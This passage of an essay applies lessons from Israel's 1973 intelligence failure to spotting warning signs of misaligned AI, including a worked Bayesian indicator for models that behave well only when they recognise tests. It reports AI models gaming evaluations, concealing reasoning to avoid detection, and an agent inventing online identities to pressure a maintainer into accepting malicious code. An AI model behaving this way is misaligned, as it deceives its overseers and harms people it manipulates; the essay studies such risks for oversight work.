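A developer can also change the system it is watching, which AMAN could not do to the Egyptian army. If a model cheats, its developer can train it until the cheating stops. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this pushes the behaviour into fringe cases without showing what caused it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to avoid detection. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expected warning shots to become rarer as systems get better at strategy, even if no one has made them safer.

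AMAN's officers had reputations to protect but did not profit from forecasting peace, whereas an AI developer sells the system it has to judge. Yudkowsky and Soares think this leads developers to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds". Anthropic provided a counterexample in September 2026 by withdrawing its more charitable explanation of the Claude break-ins, although by then the break-ins were public and outsiders could question the explanation.

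### When no single day settles the matter

The attack of 6 October 1973 ended the argument over Egypt's intentions within minutes. With AI, there may be no single event that settles the argument. Tkeshelashvili describes a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post, lists suddenness among eight conditions for an effective warning. Its example is armed robots, which arrived in steps. Drones began hunting people in Ukraine in 2024, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines. The press covered such assaults as defence-industry news, and none of the steps led to a public reckoning. The post concludes that there may be no warning that leads to an adequate response.

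Developers can lose track of gradual change in the same way if they judge each model against the last. In June 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, reported "no new concerning alignment properties" and noted that the company had assessed an earlier model, Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. Such comparisons are useful, and these do not show that Claude models are getting worse. But suppose each new model misbehaved 10% more often than the one before. No single release would look alarming, yet after ten releases the rate would be about 2.6 times the original (1.1¹⁰). A developer could catch this by comparing every release with the same earlier model and with a fixed maximum rate.

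### A worked indicator

The table sets out an indicator for the danger that a model behaves well in tests partly because it recognises them, and would break rules in real work. It adapts Anthropic's suppression experiment. All the figures are invented.

| Part | What the developer writes down before testing |
|---|---|
| Observation | In 1,000 tasks that offer a forbidden shortcut, the model takes it at least twice as often when experimenters suppress its internal signal for "this is a test" as when they apply a random disturbance of equal strength |
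| Probability if the model is misaligned in this way | 0.6 |
| Probability under the best harmless explanation | 0.1, because suppression might also happen to weaken the model's general caution |
| Premise | Suppression really does stop the model from recognising tests |
| What retires the premise | After suppression, the model still sorts tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.6 |
| Reader | An outside evaluator, who gets the raw results when the developer does and isn't told which model they concern |
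| Response | If the estimate passes 10%, the developer cuts the model off from networks and tools within a day and delays release until a different method has tested the same danger |

Suppose the developer starts with a 5% estimate that the model is misaligned in this way. If the observation occurs, its likelihood ratio of 6 raises the estimate to 24% and triggers the response. If it doesn't occur, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.9 and the estimate falls to about 2.3%. But if the model can still recognise tests after suppression, the premise is false, and the estimate should stay at 5% when the observation doesn't occur.

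The estimate depends heavily on how often harmless models would produce the same result. If suppression produced it in 30% of them, the ratio would be only 2, the estimate would reach 9.5% and no action would follow. An engineer who wanted to release the model would therefore argue for 30%. AMAN's analysts could only argue about the equivalent figure, but a developer could measure it by training some models to misbehave only when they see no sign of a test, leaving others without that training, and running the same procedure on both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment of this kind by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

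Such a measurement would be rough. If 3 of 30 harmless models showed the sign, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive may also differ from one that became deceptive by accident.

### The limits of each part

Analysts who write down an indicator in advance must still judge whether it has occurred. In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly borrowed the method of warning indicators from intelligence services. They listed seven indicators, including deception and manipulation, and defined warning levels from 0 to 5. In August, their institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scheme to that summer's incidents and chose Level 2.

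In one of the incidents, which came from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The Institute for Security and Technology counted three indicators in this case but rated it Level 3, and does not explain why. Its scheme puts three or more indicators in a single case under Level 4, and two or more in the same system under Level 3. It may have required a case to meet all of a level's conditions, and the testers had found no evidence of harm. Still, the scheme's wording supported at least two answers, even though people with no product to sell had written it only six months earlier.

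A numerical observation like the one in the table leaves less room for argument, but it can miss more. The Israeli soldiers on the canal reportedly had a list of 14 signals and saw none of them before the attack. A misaligned model might likewise break rules in ways that the 1,000 tasks don't test. If the developer also trains the model on those tasks, a good result will no longer be strong evidence that the model is aligned.

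People can manipulate the probabilities too, as a few analysts did in the CIA's Middle East reports. Recording the probabilities before the test prevents people from adjusting them to fit the result, but people could still choose convenient ones at the start. An outside evaluator could set its own probabilities, and the developer would have to explain any large difference.

The premise needs an expiry date as well as a test, because nobody at AMAN had to show that the Concept was still true after the reports of January 1973. A developer could let the premise expire with each new model unless somebody shows again that it is true. As Betts would have predicted, this check may become a formality after a few uneventful years.

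An outside reader can judge only what the developer provides, as with METR's limited investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders may also share the developer's blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that most of the evaluators in that assessment came from the same model family as the model they were judging, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. American and Israeli analysts reassured each other in much the same way in 1973.

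The planned response to a warning sign is the easiest part to change. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and Israeli analysts let their warning model lapse. Staff have less reason to deny a sign if the response causes little disruption, so the table begins with isolating the AI model rather than cancelling it.
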